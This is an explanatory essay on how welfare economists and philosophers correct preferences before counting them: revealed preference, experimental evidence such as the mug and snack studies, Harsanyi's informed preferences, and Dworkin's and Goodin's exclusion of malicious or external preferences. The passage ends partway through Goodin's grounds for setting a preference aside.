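# True, Laundered and Purified Preferences in Welfare Economics and Public Policy

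## Why economists stopped taking choices at face value

Welfare economics studies whether a policy, or any other change in circumstances, leaves people better or worse off. Welfare economists usually judge this by people's preferences, counting a person as better off the higher that person ranks the outcome. They call this the standard of preference satisfaction, and they have mostly inferred people's rankings from what they choose.

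The standard causes problems when people choose by mistake, choose differently in different settings, or want things that would hurt others. Economists and philosophers have therefore proposed correcting preferences before counting them. The economist John Harsanyi wanted to count "true" preferences, those a person would have with all the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. The political theorist Robert Goodin wrote of "laundering" preferences, which means excluding some of them. Behavioral economists, who study how people actually decide, try to "purify" preferences by working out what a person would have chosen without errors of reasoning. These proposals all modify an older theory and are hard to understand without it.

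### Preference, utility and revealed preference

A preference compares options from somebody's point of view. If Norma prefers a salad to a sandwich, she ranks the salad higher, but salads may or may not be better in any impersonal sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), preferring differs from wanting or liking one thing because it involves a comparison.

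Utility is a numerical record of such a ranking. If Norma ranks salad above soup and soup above a sandwich, an economist can write 3, 2 and 1 beside them, or 500, 12 and 1. Both records are equally good, because the only rule is that u(A) > u(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. The 500 does not mean that she enjoys salad forty times as much as soup. Earlier economists had used utility to mean something like a quantity of pleasure. In the early twentieth century Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure such a quantity and that economists should make do with rankings. Later theorists inferred something about the strength of preferences from choices among gambles, but the ranking remained the foundation.

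Paul Samuelson went a step further in 1938 with the idea of revealed preference. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he wanted to tell from a consumer's choices alone whether a change in prices had left that consumer better off. If someone takes x when they could have had y, the observer concludes that they rank x above y, without needing a theory of what goes on in the person's head. Bernheim (2008) points out in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that, for a consistent chooser, "x is revealed preferred to y" amounts to saying that the person picks x, and not y, from the pair.

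There is still disagreement over whether a preference is just such a pattern of choice or a judgment behind it. One argument for the second view is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. People choose a university course partly because of what they expect it to lead to, and if that expectation is wrong, the choice is a poor guide to what they wanted.

Inferring a ranking from choices also requires the choices to be coherent, and economists usually impose three conditions. Completeness requires that, for any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them; someone who cannot say whether losing the pyramids of Giza would be worse than losing the giant panda has an incomplete ranking. Transitivity requires that a person who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to juice also prefers tea to juice. Independence of context requires the ranking to stay the same however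 and whenever the options are presented, so that a diner who prefers fish to steak does so whichever the menu lists first.

The best-known argument for transitivity is the money pump. Imagine a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. She walks into a shop with A. The dealer sells her C for A, then B for C, then A for B. She now owns the stamp she came in with and is 30 cents poorer, and the dealer can start again. Critics doubt the argument's assumption that she will keep paying however much she has already lost.

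Choices can vary with context without being irrational. Economists often test for consistency with the weak axiom of revealed preference: a person who takes x when y is available should not take y and reject x on another occasion when both are available. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. A guest stays at a friend's house for tea when the alternative is going home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the guest goes home even though tea is still on offer. This violates the axiom, but few people would call it irrational, because the guest learned something about the friend from the offer of cocaine. Welfare economists are troubled by inconsistencies in which whatever changed between the two choices gave the person no reason to choose differently.

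### Why preferences became the measure of welfare

In a later paper, Bernheim sets out three premises behind standard welfare economics: each person is the best judge of their own well-being, coherent and stable preferences govern those judgments, and people choose in order to benefit themselves. These premises make it easier to judge whether a policy leaves someone better off, which otherwise looks like a matter of opinion. If a policy will result in Norma eating a salad instead of a sandwich, an economist need only find out whether she would choose the salad.

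Bernheim gives two reasons to accept that she is the best judge. The first is that it is her life, so her view of it should come first. The second is that she knows how she feels, while everyone else can only guess. This second reason matters most for a planner who has to decide for millions of strangers. The planner does not know who likes salad or how much anyone minds a long commute, but can learn some of this from people's choices.

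Analysts who weigh the costs and benefits of a project infer how people rank outcomes from what they would pay for them. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object that these rankings often don't match what is best for people, who care about others as well as themselves. False beliefs can also lead even a selfish person to prefer what is worse for them. They conclude that welfare does not consist in satisfying preferences, though preferences may still be decent evidence of it. Sarch (2015) replies that this defense of preferences as evidence is incomplete until someone shows that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available. Hausman (2012), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, also denies that satisfying even informed and rational preferences constitutes well-being.

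This disagreement affects what a correction is for. If preferences are only evidence of welfare, correcting them means removing errors from that evidence, and other evidence about the person's life can help. If welfare consists in satisfying preferences, the economist has to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences counts, and has nothing further to check the answer against.

### The mug and the snack

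For a long time economists could treat inconsistent choices as noise. That became harder when experiments revealed large, predictable inconsistencies. Two of these come up often.

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect* (1990), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler randomly divided 77 students at Simon Fraser University in Canada into three groups. Sellers received a coffee mug and said whether they would sell it at each of a series of prices from $0 to $9.25. Choosers received no mug and said whether they would rather have a mug or the cash at each amount. Buyers said whether they would buy a mug at each price. The median valuation was $7.12 among sellers, $3.12 among choosers and $2.87 among buyers. A repeat with 117 students at the University of British Columbia produced medians of $7.00, $3.50 and $2.00.

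The important comparison is between sellers and choosers, because they had the same options. Both would leave the room with either a mug or a sum of money, and neither had to pay anything. Only the frame (how the experimenters presented the choice) differed, so sellers were thinking about losing a mug and choosers about gaining one.

Other experiments in the series make it unlikely that the students were confused about trading. When Kahneman and colleagues had students trade tokens with a fixed cash value, the number of trades reached 91% of what theory predicted. Under the same rules, it averaged 31% for mugs, pens and binoculars, and the gap between buyers and sellers did not close over four or five rounds. No student in the mug experiment answered as both seller and chooser, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within one person. But chance decided who got a mug, so it is hard to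 believe that the sellers happened to be the people who liked mugs more.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, explain why this is a problem for welfare economics. Being told that you already own a mug is a poor reason to value it twice as much, and in that sense the pattern looks irrational. But this does not establish that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low. An official compensating people for lost mugs could cut the bill by more than half by switching from one question to the other, and the data would not show which question to use.

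The second experiment kept the frame the same and varied the chooser's hunger. In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered free snacks to 200 employees of banks, shops, a hospital and other workplaces in Amsterdam. The employees chose a snack to be delivered a week later, either a healthy one (apples and bananas) or an unhealthy one (chocolate bars, crisps and nuts). Some chose just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. The promised delivery time varied in the same way, which made four groups of 50. The table gives the share who picked an unhealthy snack.

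| When the employee chose | For delivery after lunch | For delivery in the late afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| After lunch | 26% | 56% |
| Late afternoon | 44% | 78% |

The difference between the columns reflects sensible planning, since people expected to want something more filling at five o'clock. But asking late in the afternoon also raised the share of unhealthy picks by about 20 percentage points for either delivery time. This difference between the rows is puzzling because an employee's hunger next week does not depend on what time they are asked about it today.

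Read and van Leeuwen think the preferences that should matter are the ones the person will have when the snack arrives. For a late-afternoon delivery, that favors the choices people made while hungry, which included more chocolate. For a delivery after lunch, it favors the choices of people who had just eaten, which included more fruit. A public health official would presumably prefer fruit both times.

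Then the researchers came back with the snacks and let everyone choose again. Depending on the group, 62% to 82% of those who had ordered fruit now took something unhealthy. At most 8% in any group switched the other way. The same pattern appeared among people who were equally hungry both times, so misjudging their future appetite cannot be the whole explanation. Read and van Leeuwen suggest that these people had been trying to impose self-control on their later selves. If so, an economist who wants to respect each person's own judgment still has to choose between the person's earlier plan and their later choice.

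Infante and colleagues argue, as they do about the mugs, that the time of day when people are asked is no reason to choose a different snack, but that this does not settle whether the apple or the chocolate bar is the rational choice. They find the same problem in the Allais choices between gambles, where many people violate the standard theory of choice under risk, but the theory gives no reason to revise one answer rather than the other.

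### When the mistake is plain

Some energy markets offer an easier case, because competing suppliers sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and it seems safe to assume that a customer would rather pay less for the same amount of electricity. Wilson and Waddams Price (2010), in *Do consumers switch to the best supplier?*, examined two datasets on British customers. Those who switched supplier purely for price reasons together captured less than half of the savings available to them. That alone might reflect the difficulty of comparing tariffs. But at least 17% of customers ended up worse off by switching, and this difficulty cannot explain why anyone would go to the effort of changing to a worse deal. The researchers also ruled out the possibility that customers had misjudged how much electricity they would use.

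Here the economist can say who made a mistake and by how much, because the tariffs can be ranked from cheapest to most expensive regardless of how the customer sees them. Infante and colleagues point out that no such independent ranking exists for keeping a mug or eating an apple.

Bernheim distinguishes direct judgments, which concern things a person wants for their own sake, from indirect judgments, which concern the means to those things. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She must choose between a red box of apples and a yellow box of pears, and she takes the yellow box because she misremembers it as containing bananas. Her direct judgment about fruit is fine, but her indirect judgment about the boxes is faulty because she is wrong about what is inside. Bernheim argues that behavioral economics has discredited some indirect judgments and no direct ones.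 The electricity customer fits this account well, with the tariff as the box and the bill as the fruit. The mug seller fits less easily, since it is hard to name any fact about the mug that the seller has got wrong.

### Three reasons for correcting a preference

Behavioral economists usually cite error as the reason for overriding a choice, but it is one of three reasons that are often mixed together. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, mentions all three while surveying the arguments against taking preferences as they are.

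When a preference rests on error, the correction is based on something the person already wants. The customer on the expensive tariff wanted cheap electricity all along and would presumably say so on seeing the two bills side by side.

A preference can also be morally objectionable. Somebody who wants a neighbor to suffer may have all the facts right and a consistent ranking, so more information will not remove the wish. Harsanyi proposed excluding such antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy and malice. The reason for excluding them is moral and concerns the harm to the neighbor. The malicious person may well be better off, by their own ranking, if the wish is fulfilled. Fumagalli reports that some philosophers and economists for this reason resist building the exclusion into a theory of individual welfare, whatever they think of malice.

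Bad conditions can distort a person's preferences even when the person has made no error and bears no ill will. A woman who grew up with no chance of an education may have stopped wanting one, though she knows what schools offer and wishes nobody harm. Philosophers call this an adaptive preference, meaning that she has come to want only what her circumstances allow. Giving her more facts may not change it, because the objection is to how she formed it. An analyst can identify an overcharged customer by checking the bill against a price list, but discounting this woman's preference requires a view of what she would have wanted if she had grown up with access to education.

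## What a person would want with full information and careful reasoning

Harsanyi designed his correction mainly for preferences that rest on error. As a utilitarian, he judged rules and actions by how well they serve everyone's interests added together, and he measured those interests by preferences. Earlier utilitarians, who cared about pleasure, could call a want irrational if its object would bring no pleasure. It is less obvious how a preference could be mistaken if preferences themselves set the standard. Harsanyi thought that it could be, and that one could show this without an outside standard.

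### Manifest and true preferences

Harsanyi separated a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones a person's behavior shows, even if they come from false beliefs, careless reasoning or emotions strong enough to hinder rational choice. True preferences are those the person would have with the relevant facts, careful reasoning and a suitable state of mind. An employee might quit over a pay cut because she misread the letter, forgot about next month's rent and lost her temper. Her preference for quitting would then meet none of the three conditions. Harsanyi wanted utilitarians to count only true preferences, excluding antisocial ones.

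Harsanyi defended this approach against the worry that it overrules people by appealing to a principle he called preference autonomy, which holds that a person's own wants and preferences are the final test of what is good or bad for that person. He thought that saying someone wants a thing that is bad for them makes sense only as a claim that their deeper preferences conflict with what they are now trying to get. On this view, telling the employee that she is making a mistake means telling her that by quitting she will lose something she wants more. An adviser who thinks her job is vulgar cannot count that against the job.

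Harsanyi later renamed true preferences "informed preferences" in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. His example is Ron, who has pneumonia. Ron's actual preference is for medicine B, but only medicine A works on his infection. His informed preference is for A, because he would want it if he knew the medical facts. The new definition refers only to information and making full use of it. Harsanyi also excluded "spurious" preferences, such as a compulsion to wash one's hands all day or a taste that people have talked themselves into because it is fashionable.

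Nobody can observe an informed preference directly, but Harsanyi suggested two ways to infer one. The first is to look at what the person already wants and ask which option serves it best, as with Ron and the medicines. The second is to look at what well-informed people prefer and assume that this person would agree, unless something prevents this person from enjoying the benefit. The second method is in tension with preference autonomy because it infers one person's preferences from other people's.

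### Who supplies the facts

In a note to the same paper, Harsanyi concedes that observers can only use the best information they have, which may be wrong. Two doctors who disagree about pneumonia will therefore attribute different informed preferences to Ron. Ron himself will use the information that led him to choose B, so he will conclude that B is his informed preference. Only someone who knows more than Ron, or believes they do, will conclude that his actual and informed preferences differ.

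Heath (1988) had already objected to an earlier version of the definition in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*. That version used the phrases "due reflection" and "all relevant information," and Heath asks how much reflection is due and how an observer can tell which information is relevant. Harsanyi's observer is supposed to judge each person's situation by that person's own tastes, but first has to decide which of those tastes are reasonable. Heath argues that the observer can decide this only by using the observer's own standards, and he worries that governments would end up forcing people to buy insurance or visit the dentist twice a year.

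Harsanyi treats coercion as a separate question. He would allow force only to prevent utterly intolerable damage to the person or serious damage to innocent bystanders. Short of that, people may refuse to help someone but may not use force. They can decline to buy an alcoholic another drink, for example, but can't forcibly stop him from drinking. This addresses the worry about the dentist but not the one about standards. The worry about standards is mild in Ron's case, because laboratory tests can show which medicine works. It is more serious when the observer has to decide how long somebody should have thought about changing careers.

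### A smoker under three tests

Harsanyi's other main example is Jack, a heavy smoker. After much soul-searching, Jack decides that the pleasure is not worth the risk to his health, but he still lights up almost every time he feels the urge. Harsanyi points out that "Jack's desire to quit is stronger" could mean that he feels it more intensely, that he usually acts on it, or that he would choose to satisfy it over the desire to smoke if he could satisfy only one. The craving may well be stronger in the first two senses. Harsanyi thinks the third sense determines Jack's preference, and he takes Jack's seeking medical help as evidence that the preference is genuine. Since Jack decided after considering the facts, it is also his informed preference. If he had considered the same facts and decided to keep smoking, Harsanyi would have to accept that too, as he does for drug users.

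The philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a different test in 1979. He considered a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy" and irrational if it would not. In this process, a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at suitable moments. Brandt excluded praise, blame, rewards, appeals to anyone's prestige and relaxation exercises because he wanted only facts and logic to affect the result.

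Suppose Jack pictures diseased lungs every morning for a year. If his craving to smoke fades, it is irrational by Brandt's test. If it persists, it counts as rational, even though Jack wishes he could be rid of it. Brandt accepted that some desires people learn firmly at an early age would resist all such treatment and so count as rational. In *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Sennett considers this a serious mistake, because the same reasoning applies to compulsive eaters who know the dangers and alcoholics who have lost their families and jobs. He suggests a third category, "non-rational," for desires on which the facts have no effect. Harsanyi objects that Brandt has replaced Jack's own judgment with a psychological procedure that Jack does not control. If thinking about the facts does not cure him, he can still try medication or hypnosis.

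Brandt could reply that by "rational" he means only that facts and logic give no grounds for criticizing the desire. But he also wanted "rationally desired" to replace the word "good," and a craving that Jack cannot shake off is a poor guide to what is good for him. The test works better before a habit has formed. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a chapter on his theory, describes a 20-year-old who knows that at 60 he will greatly fear dying from lung cancer, but finds 60 too far away to worry about. If the facts could extinguish his desire to start smoking, he would not start, and this might help satisfy his later desires.

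In an essay from 1986, reprinted in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), Railton treats the informed person as an adviser. For a person A, he imagines A+, a version of A who has complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings and never errs in reasoning about means. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's situation, rather than what A+ wants for himself. The distinction matters because A and A+ have different needs. A+ already knows the way and has no use for a map, but he would want A to want one.

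Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how unpleasant Lonnie would find clear liquids, but would still want him to want them. According to Railton, clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus wants him to want them. Those facts also explain why Lonnie-Plus wants this.

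Under this test, the advice for Jack takes his weaknesses into account. Jack-Plus knows how much Jack enjoys cigarettes, how risky they are and how often his resolutions fail. He might want Jack to want to quit or, if he foresees that Jack cannot quit alone, to want a place in a clinic. Ron gets medicine A under all three tests. Their results differ for Jack because Harsanyi relies on what Jack would judge best, Brandt on how Jack's desires would react to the facts, and Railton on what a better-informed Jack would advise.

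### Correcting means and correcting ends

Ron and Lonnie both want to get better and are wrong only about how. Regan (1985), in *On Preferences and Promises*, asks whether Harsanyi means to correct anything beyond this kind of mistake. In one of Regan's examples, Jones wants to go to Chicago to see his friend Brown, without knowing that Brown has moved to Los Angeles. Correcting this preference is easy to defend but leaves Jones's ultimate aims unchanged. In another example, an adult wants artistic achievement because, as a child, she misunderstood what would please her parents. Correcting her preference would change what she wants for its own sake.

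Harsanyi's definition applies to ultimate aims as well as means, because it requires all relevant facts and not only facts about means. He later explained that when people prefer one concert to another, they rely on beliefs about what each will be like, including how good the music will be, which they value for its own sake. If those beliefs are false, learning the facts can change what they want for its own sake as well as what they want as a means. But once people have all the facts, Harsanyi thinks, their psychological drives determine what they want.

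He gives the example of Peter, who is good at both mathematics and history and chooses to become a historian. An observer may say that Peter has misjudged his abilities, how long his interest will last or his chances of finding a job, but not that he chose wrongly because mathematics is the nobler subject, if Peter doesn't care about that. Under this definition, then, an observer can correct an ultimate aim when the person is wrong about what they are aiming at, but can't remove it for being unworthy or merely for having a bad origin. The would-be artist keeps her aim if she would still want it knowing all the facts about her childhood, and many adaptive preferences would survive in the same way.

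Regan doubts that a preference theorist can justify even this much. The artist's only actual aims are her present ones, and it is hard to see how satisfying hypothetical aims at their expense does her any good. Harsanyi might instead say only that she should think carefully until her actual aims match her informed ones. But then he needs a reason why she should, and the obvious one is that she would enjoy life more. Regan replies that she might not, since her informed aims could be harder to achieve. He adds that this reason treats enjoyment as the real good, the view that preference theorists set out to replace.

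The philosopher David Enoch makes a related argument, which a reader quotes in the comments on gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. People check the batteries in a watch because the watch is supposed to track the time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, nobody would have this reason to check the batteries. Similarly, improving the conditions under which people form preferences makes sense if preferences track what is good for them, but is harder to explain if preferences are what make things good for them.

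A partial answer is that people want things as they picture them, and the picture can be wrong. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel 2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. She wants the marriage she imagines, which is not available. With the facts, she could see what she is actually choosing between, so using them respects her aims and does not assume that only enjoyment matters. But this answer does not cover cases where information changes a preference that never rested on a mistake. Somebody who knows perfectly well how restaurant kitchens work might lose all pleasure in eating out after picturing the drains every night for a month. The old pleasure would count as irrational under Brandt's test.

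Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that Railton's test also loses its grip on things people want for their own sake. Zhuang's David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, unaware that there is a music festival nearby. Would David-Plus want him to go? Zhuang thinks every way of answering leads to trouble:

- If nobody but David-Plus can say, the account explains what is good for David by what David would think good for him, which is circular.
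- If the answer comes from the tastes David has now, what is good for him depends on his state of mind, and Railton wanted it to depend on facts independent of his opinions.
- If the answer comes from tastes that only David-Plus has, it gives no reason to a David who feels nothing for music.

The first two points are less damaging than they look. David may have a definite reaction to music even if outsiders cannot predict it. Railton also openly says that what is good for people depends on what they are like, and David's tastes are facts about him whether or not he has noticed them. The third point is more serious, because David-Plus may no longer be a suitable judge for David.

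### Whether the adviser is still the right judge

Connie Rosati developed this objection in a 1995 article. According to Norlin's (1995) review, Rosati starts from the premises that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about, and that an adviser who fully understands the person's options may need emotional capacities the person lacks. Suppose a woman freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to empathize with the friends to understand how this feels to them. The adviser may then care about their feelings when she does not, and advise her accordingly. Rosati concludes that such advice need have no authority over her, any more than a person who hates chocolate must order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would want it.

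Norlin replies that the argument affects only theories that require complete information. A theory based on what people would want if they knew everything they are capable of knowing might escape it. Such a theory is less ambitious, but it suits Ron, who can understand a sentence about pneumonia without becoming a different person. Rosati also claims that these theories cannot handle questions about what kind of person to become, because they identify people with their current motives. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu responds by counting a person's ideals among those motives. If the blunt friend would like to be kinder, her adviser can use that wish, but Beaulieu's reply does not help if she has no such wish.

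Some cases need only a more careful description of the preference. The philosopher James Griffin imagined a man who dislikes caviar now but would love it after training his palate. It would be silly to serve him caviar today on the grounds that an informed version of him likes it. Harsanyi replies that the man's informed preference is for caviar only with a trained palate. Railton's version gives the same result, since A+ takes A's present tastes into account.

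Railton's version has a further problem. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed adviser cannot want a person to want something it would be irrational for that person to want, and that the theory must specify how the person could rationally come to want it. What A+ could reliably convey to A therefore limits what A+ can reasonably want for him. Lonnie-Plus would have to find some way to tell Lonnie that he is dehydrated, because a sudden, unexplained wish for clear liquids would make little sense to Lonnie.

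### Comparing whole lives

So far the adviser has compared drinks and medicines. Choices such as whether to have children or join a monastery involve whole ways of living, and here Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concludes that the approach is unworkable. Gwern reconstructs the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. To rank possible lives correctly, the adviser must know what each one is like for the person living it.
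2. Some of this knowledge comes only from living the life.
3. If the adviser lives the lives one after another and remembers them, each changes how the next one feels. Someone who remembers raising a family in a previous life does not meet a first child as a newcomer.
4. If the adviser forgets each life before starting the next, the result is a series of separate verdicts, which may conflict.

Because of the third step, the ranking could depend on the order in which the adviser experiences the lives, and nothing about the person makes one order correct.

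Critics have attacked most of these steps. Gwern reports that Anton Tupa, in a 2006 doctoral thesis, rejects the second step, arguing that an adviser can judge a life from facts about it without having lived it. Gwern rejects the demand for an adviser who never makes mistakes, since no moral theory could meet it. Stephen Campbell notes that people compare ice cream flavors well enough without perfect precision. These replies keep the approach usable for ordinary purposes but weaken its claim to authority, because if the adviser is fallible and the order in which the adviser experiences lives affects the advice, a person who disagrees with it may be right.

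Rosati goes further and doubts that a fully informed adviser would have any settled ranking. Choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves the adviser's tastes unchanged, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined indifference also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Anyone able to appreciate both lives from the inside would have to be so changeable that they would lack the stable personality needed to prefer one. Norlin responds that Rosati shows only that such a person is hard to imagine, not that one is impossible.

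A more accommodating response, from a commenter on gwern's post, is to accept gaps in the ranking. If some equally well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some recommend the other, then neither is better for that person. As an account of what is good for people, this seems reasonable. It is awkward for welfare economics, because no single utility function can represent a ranking with gaps. Suppose two equally informed versions of Peter assign these utilities:

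| | History | Mathematics | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Second version | 1 | 2 | 0 |

If an economist counts one option as better for Peter only when both versions of him rank it higher, the economist can say that either career is better than unemployment, but not which career is better. This partial ranking doesn't provide the single number per outcome that Harsanyi needs to add Peter's welfare to other people's.

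### Preferences that reach beyond one's own life

Even settled, informed preferences may not measure how well a person's life goes. *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration* (Sobel 1998) asks readers whether they would rather save 10,000 acres of rain forest or get an important boost to their career. Somebody could know all the facts and choose the forest without thinking that this is better for them. If a theory based on informed preferences counts this preference as part of the person's well-being, it makes self-sacrifice impossible, because whatever people prefer on reflection is automatically best for them. If the theory leaves that preference out, it needs a rule for which preferences to exclude, and it no longer counts everything that matters to the person.

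Counting every preference also penalizes fair-minded people. In an example Sobel takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard, Iago wants a whole cake. Desdemona would happily eat all of it if it would otherwise go to waste, but she thinks an even split is fair. A planner who gives their preferences equal weight might give Iago three-quarters, midway between half and the whole. Sobel points out that if Desdemona accepts the planner's theory, she will regard three-quarters for Iago as fair and prefer it, so the planner will then give him seven-eighths. After n rounds Iago has 1 − (1/2)^(n+1) of the cake, which approaches all of it. More information would not help Desdemona, since she has made no mistake about the facts.

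Sobel names Harsanyi among the theorists who are unclear about whether any preferences need screening out. Harsanyi did address the question in his later paper, where he doubted that a special rule was necessary, because sensible people would give very low priority to remote parts of the world and the distant future. This seems wrong about many conservationists, who might care even more about the forest after learning more about it. Harsanyi added that the calculation of social utility should in any case exclude these and all other "external" preferences. This exclusion could stop Iago from benefiting from Desdemona's fairness, but it would also give no weight to the conservationist's concern for the forest.

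Sobel prefers an "autonomy principle," under which each informed person chooses which of their concerns should count on their behalf, knowing how the planner will combine them with everyone else's. Desdemona could put forward her liking for cake and leave fairness to the procedure, and the conservationist could put forward a concern for the forest. Sobel does not claim that the result would measure well-being. For example, someone who wants to achieve a goal without anyone's help would not put it forward, though achieving it could still make their life go better.

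## Leaving objectionable preferences out of the count

Correcting people's errors, as Harsanyi proposed, would not stop a sadist from enjoying other people's pain. A planner who adds up everyone's satisfactions has to include this enjoyment, and if there is enough of it, the total may be higher if the sadist is allowed to hurt people.

*A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) describes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A society has two members, one richer than the other. In one version, the government gives some of the richer person's wealth to the poorer one. In the other, it lets the poorer person enjoy torturing the richer one. Each person ends up with the same utility in both versions. Sen calls the view that only people's levels of utility matter in judging outcomes "welfarism", and a welfarist has to call the two versions equally good.

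The utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare replied that such cases are unrealistic. He thought no actual Nazi wanted to be rid of Jews so intensely that this outweighed the victims' suffering. Chang answers that nobody's desire has to be that intense, because enough persecutors will outweigh a small enough number of victims, however little satisfaction each persecutor gets. The satisfaction that racists get could also decide more everyday questions, such as whether to adopt an immigration rule or a school policy that is otherwise a close call.

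### Antisocial and external preferences

In a passage Chang quotes, Harsanyi argued for excluding preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. In his view, utilitarians' reason for caring about other people's preferences is general goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill toward a bully gives nobody a duty to help him hurt his victim. This excludes only the bully's hostile wishes. His wishes for food and friendship still count because he remains a member of the moral community.

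But Harsanyi's list of four motives does not include a rule for recognizing them. It is not obvious, for example, that a worker's resentment of an employer who cheated him should be excluded along with sadism. Harsanyi acknowledged that a satisfactory theory of legitimate interests would be a major step forward.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed a broader exclusion. His 1976 essay in The New York Review of Books discusses a black applicant named Sweatt, whom the University of Texas Law School rejected in 1945 because state law allowed only whites to attend. Dworkin imagines an unprejudiced admissions committee that still defends the rule. The committee predicts that law firms would lose business if they hired black lawyers, and that alumni would give less if the school admitted a black student. If these predictions are right, a calculation of the general benefit might favor segregation,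 because it would include the effects of other people's prejudice.

Dworkin proposed counting only personal preferences, which concern a person's own enjoyment of goods or opportunities, and ignoring external preferences, which concern what other people get. BLTC Research illustrates this with two people who want to be rich. Both wishes count, but if one of them also wants the other to be poor, that further wish does not. Either kind of preference can lead someone to support the same policy. A white applicant might favor segregation because it improves his own chances of a place or because he despises black people, and Dworkin would exclude only the second preference.

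Dworkin said that including external preferences would be a form of double counting, since people's chances would then depend on how much others liked them as well as on competing demands for the same goods. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied that leaving these preferences out looks more like undercounting, because it ignores something people care about. Dworkin later explained that "double counting" was meant only to summarize his argument, which was that utilitarianism gives everyone's preferences equal weight and so can't be neutral toward a Nazi's preference that some people's wishes should count for less. Chang thinks a utilitarian could consider that preference mistaken and still count it without contradiction, but would then be sacrificing some people's interests to a political theory the utilitarian believes is false.

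Dworkin's rule also excludes many preferences that seem harmless. It excludes kind wishes for particular people, because a planner who counted them would favor those with many friends. Harsanyi at first counted such altruism and later agreed to exclude it. Dworkin would even ignore personal preferences that come from moral views. Chang points out that a planner following this rule would see no benefit in the satisfaction environmentalists get from recycling and would have a reason to make them recycle less. Chang therefore counts moral convictions when they shape what people want for their own lives and excludes them only when they concern how others should live.

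### Blocking preferences or blocking results

In *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, Goodin (1995) distinguishes two ways of dealing with objectionable preferences. An output filter rules out certain results, however much people want them. Legal rights mostly work this way. A right to worship, for example, stops a majority from closing a temple. An input filter excludes certain preferences from the count.

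Suppose a town with 20 established residents and 4 newcomers runs evening classes. The council can hold shared classes, put the newcomers in separate classes in a worse room, or bar them. Each resident gets 5 units of satisfaction from attending, whatever the council decides. The residents also dislike the newcomers, so each gets 1 more unit if the newcomers are separated or 2 more if they are barred. Each newcomer gets 5 units from shared classes, 2 from separate ones and 0 from being barred.

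| | Shared | Separate | Barred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents, from attending | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Residents, from malice | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Newcomers | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Total with malice | 120 | 128 | 140 |
| Total without malice | 120 | 108 | 100 |

If the council counts every preference, it will bar the newcomers. A right to attend would remove that option, but the council would then choose separate classes, by 128 to 120, still because of malicious preferences. If it leaves those preferences out of the count, it will choose shared classes instead. Goodin notes that an output filter in general still lets perverse preferences affect the choice among the remaining options.

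Giving malice a lower weight would not reliably solve the problem. If malice counted for a quarter of its value, it would no longer change the decision in this town. But with 60 residents, at that same weight, barring the newcomers would beat shared classes by 330 to 320. Chang therefore wants to exclude such satisfactions entirely.

Goodin gives two further reasons for preferring input filters. One is that defenders of rights have trouble saying what the rights should protect. They cannot limit protection to actions that affect nobody else, because almost every action affects somebody. John Stuart Mill limited it to actions that don't damage the interests people have a right to, but that requires already knowing what rights people have. The other reason is that a right blocks the result only after officials have counted the residents' contempt in the policy's favor, which Goodin considers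 humiliating in itself.

The argument about respect is the stronger of the two. An input filter also requires somebody to decide which preferences to exclude, so it faces a version of the difficulty with rights. Goodin hopes to draw most of this boundary from people's own preferences.

### Five grounds for leaving a preference out

Goodin finds five grounds for ignoring a preference by looking at why people want what they want, what else they want, and how their wants fit together. A hard test for each ground is whether it applies to a well-informed, unashamed sadist.

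Some choices don't reflect what people want. Goodin considers smokers' failed attempts to quit better evidence of their preferences than their continued smoking. People may also dodge the taxes that pay for a road even though they would rather have everyone pay, themselves included, than have no road. Ignoring such choices helps satisfy people's actual preferences. But it doesn't exclude the sadist's preferences, because his choices accurately reflect what he wants.

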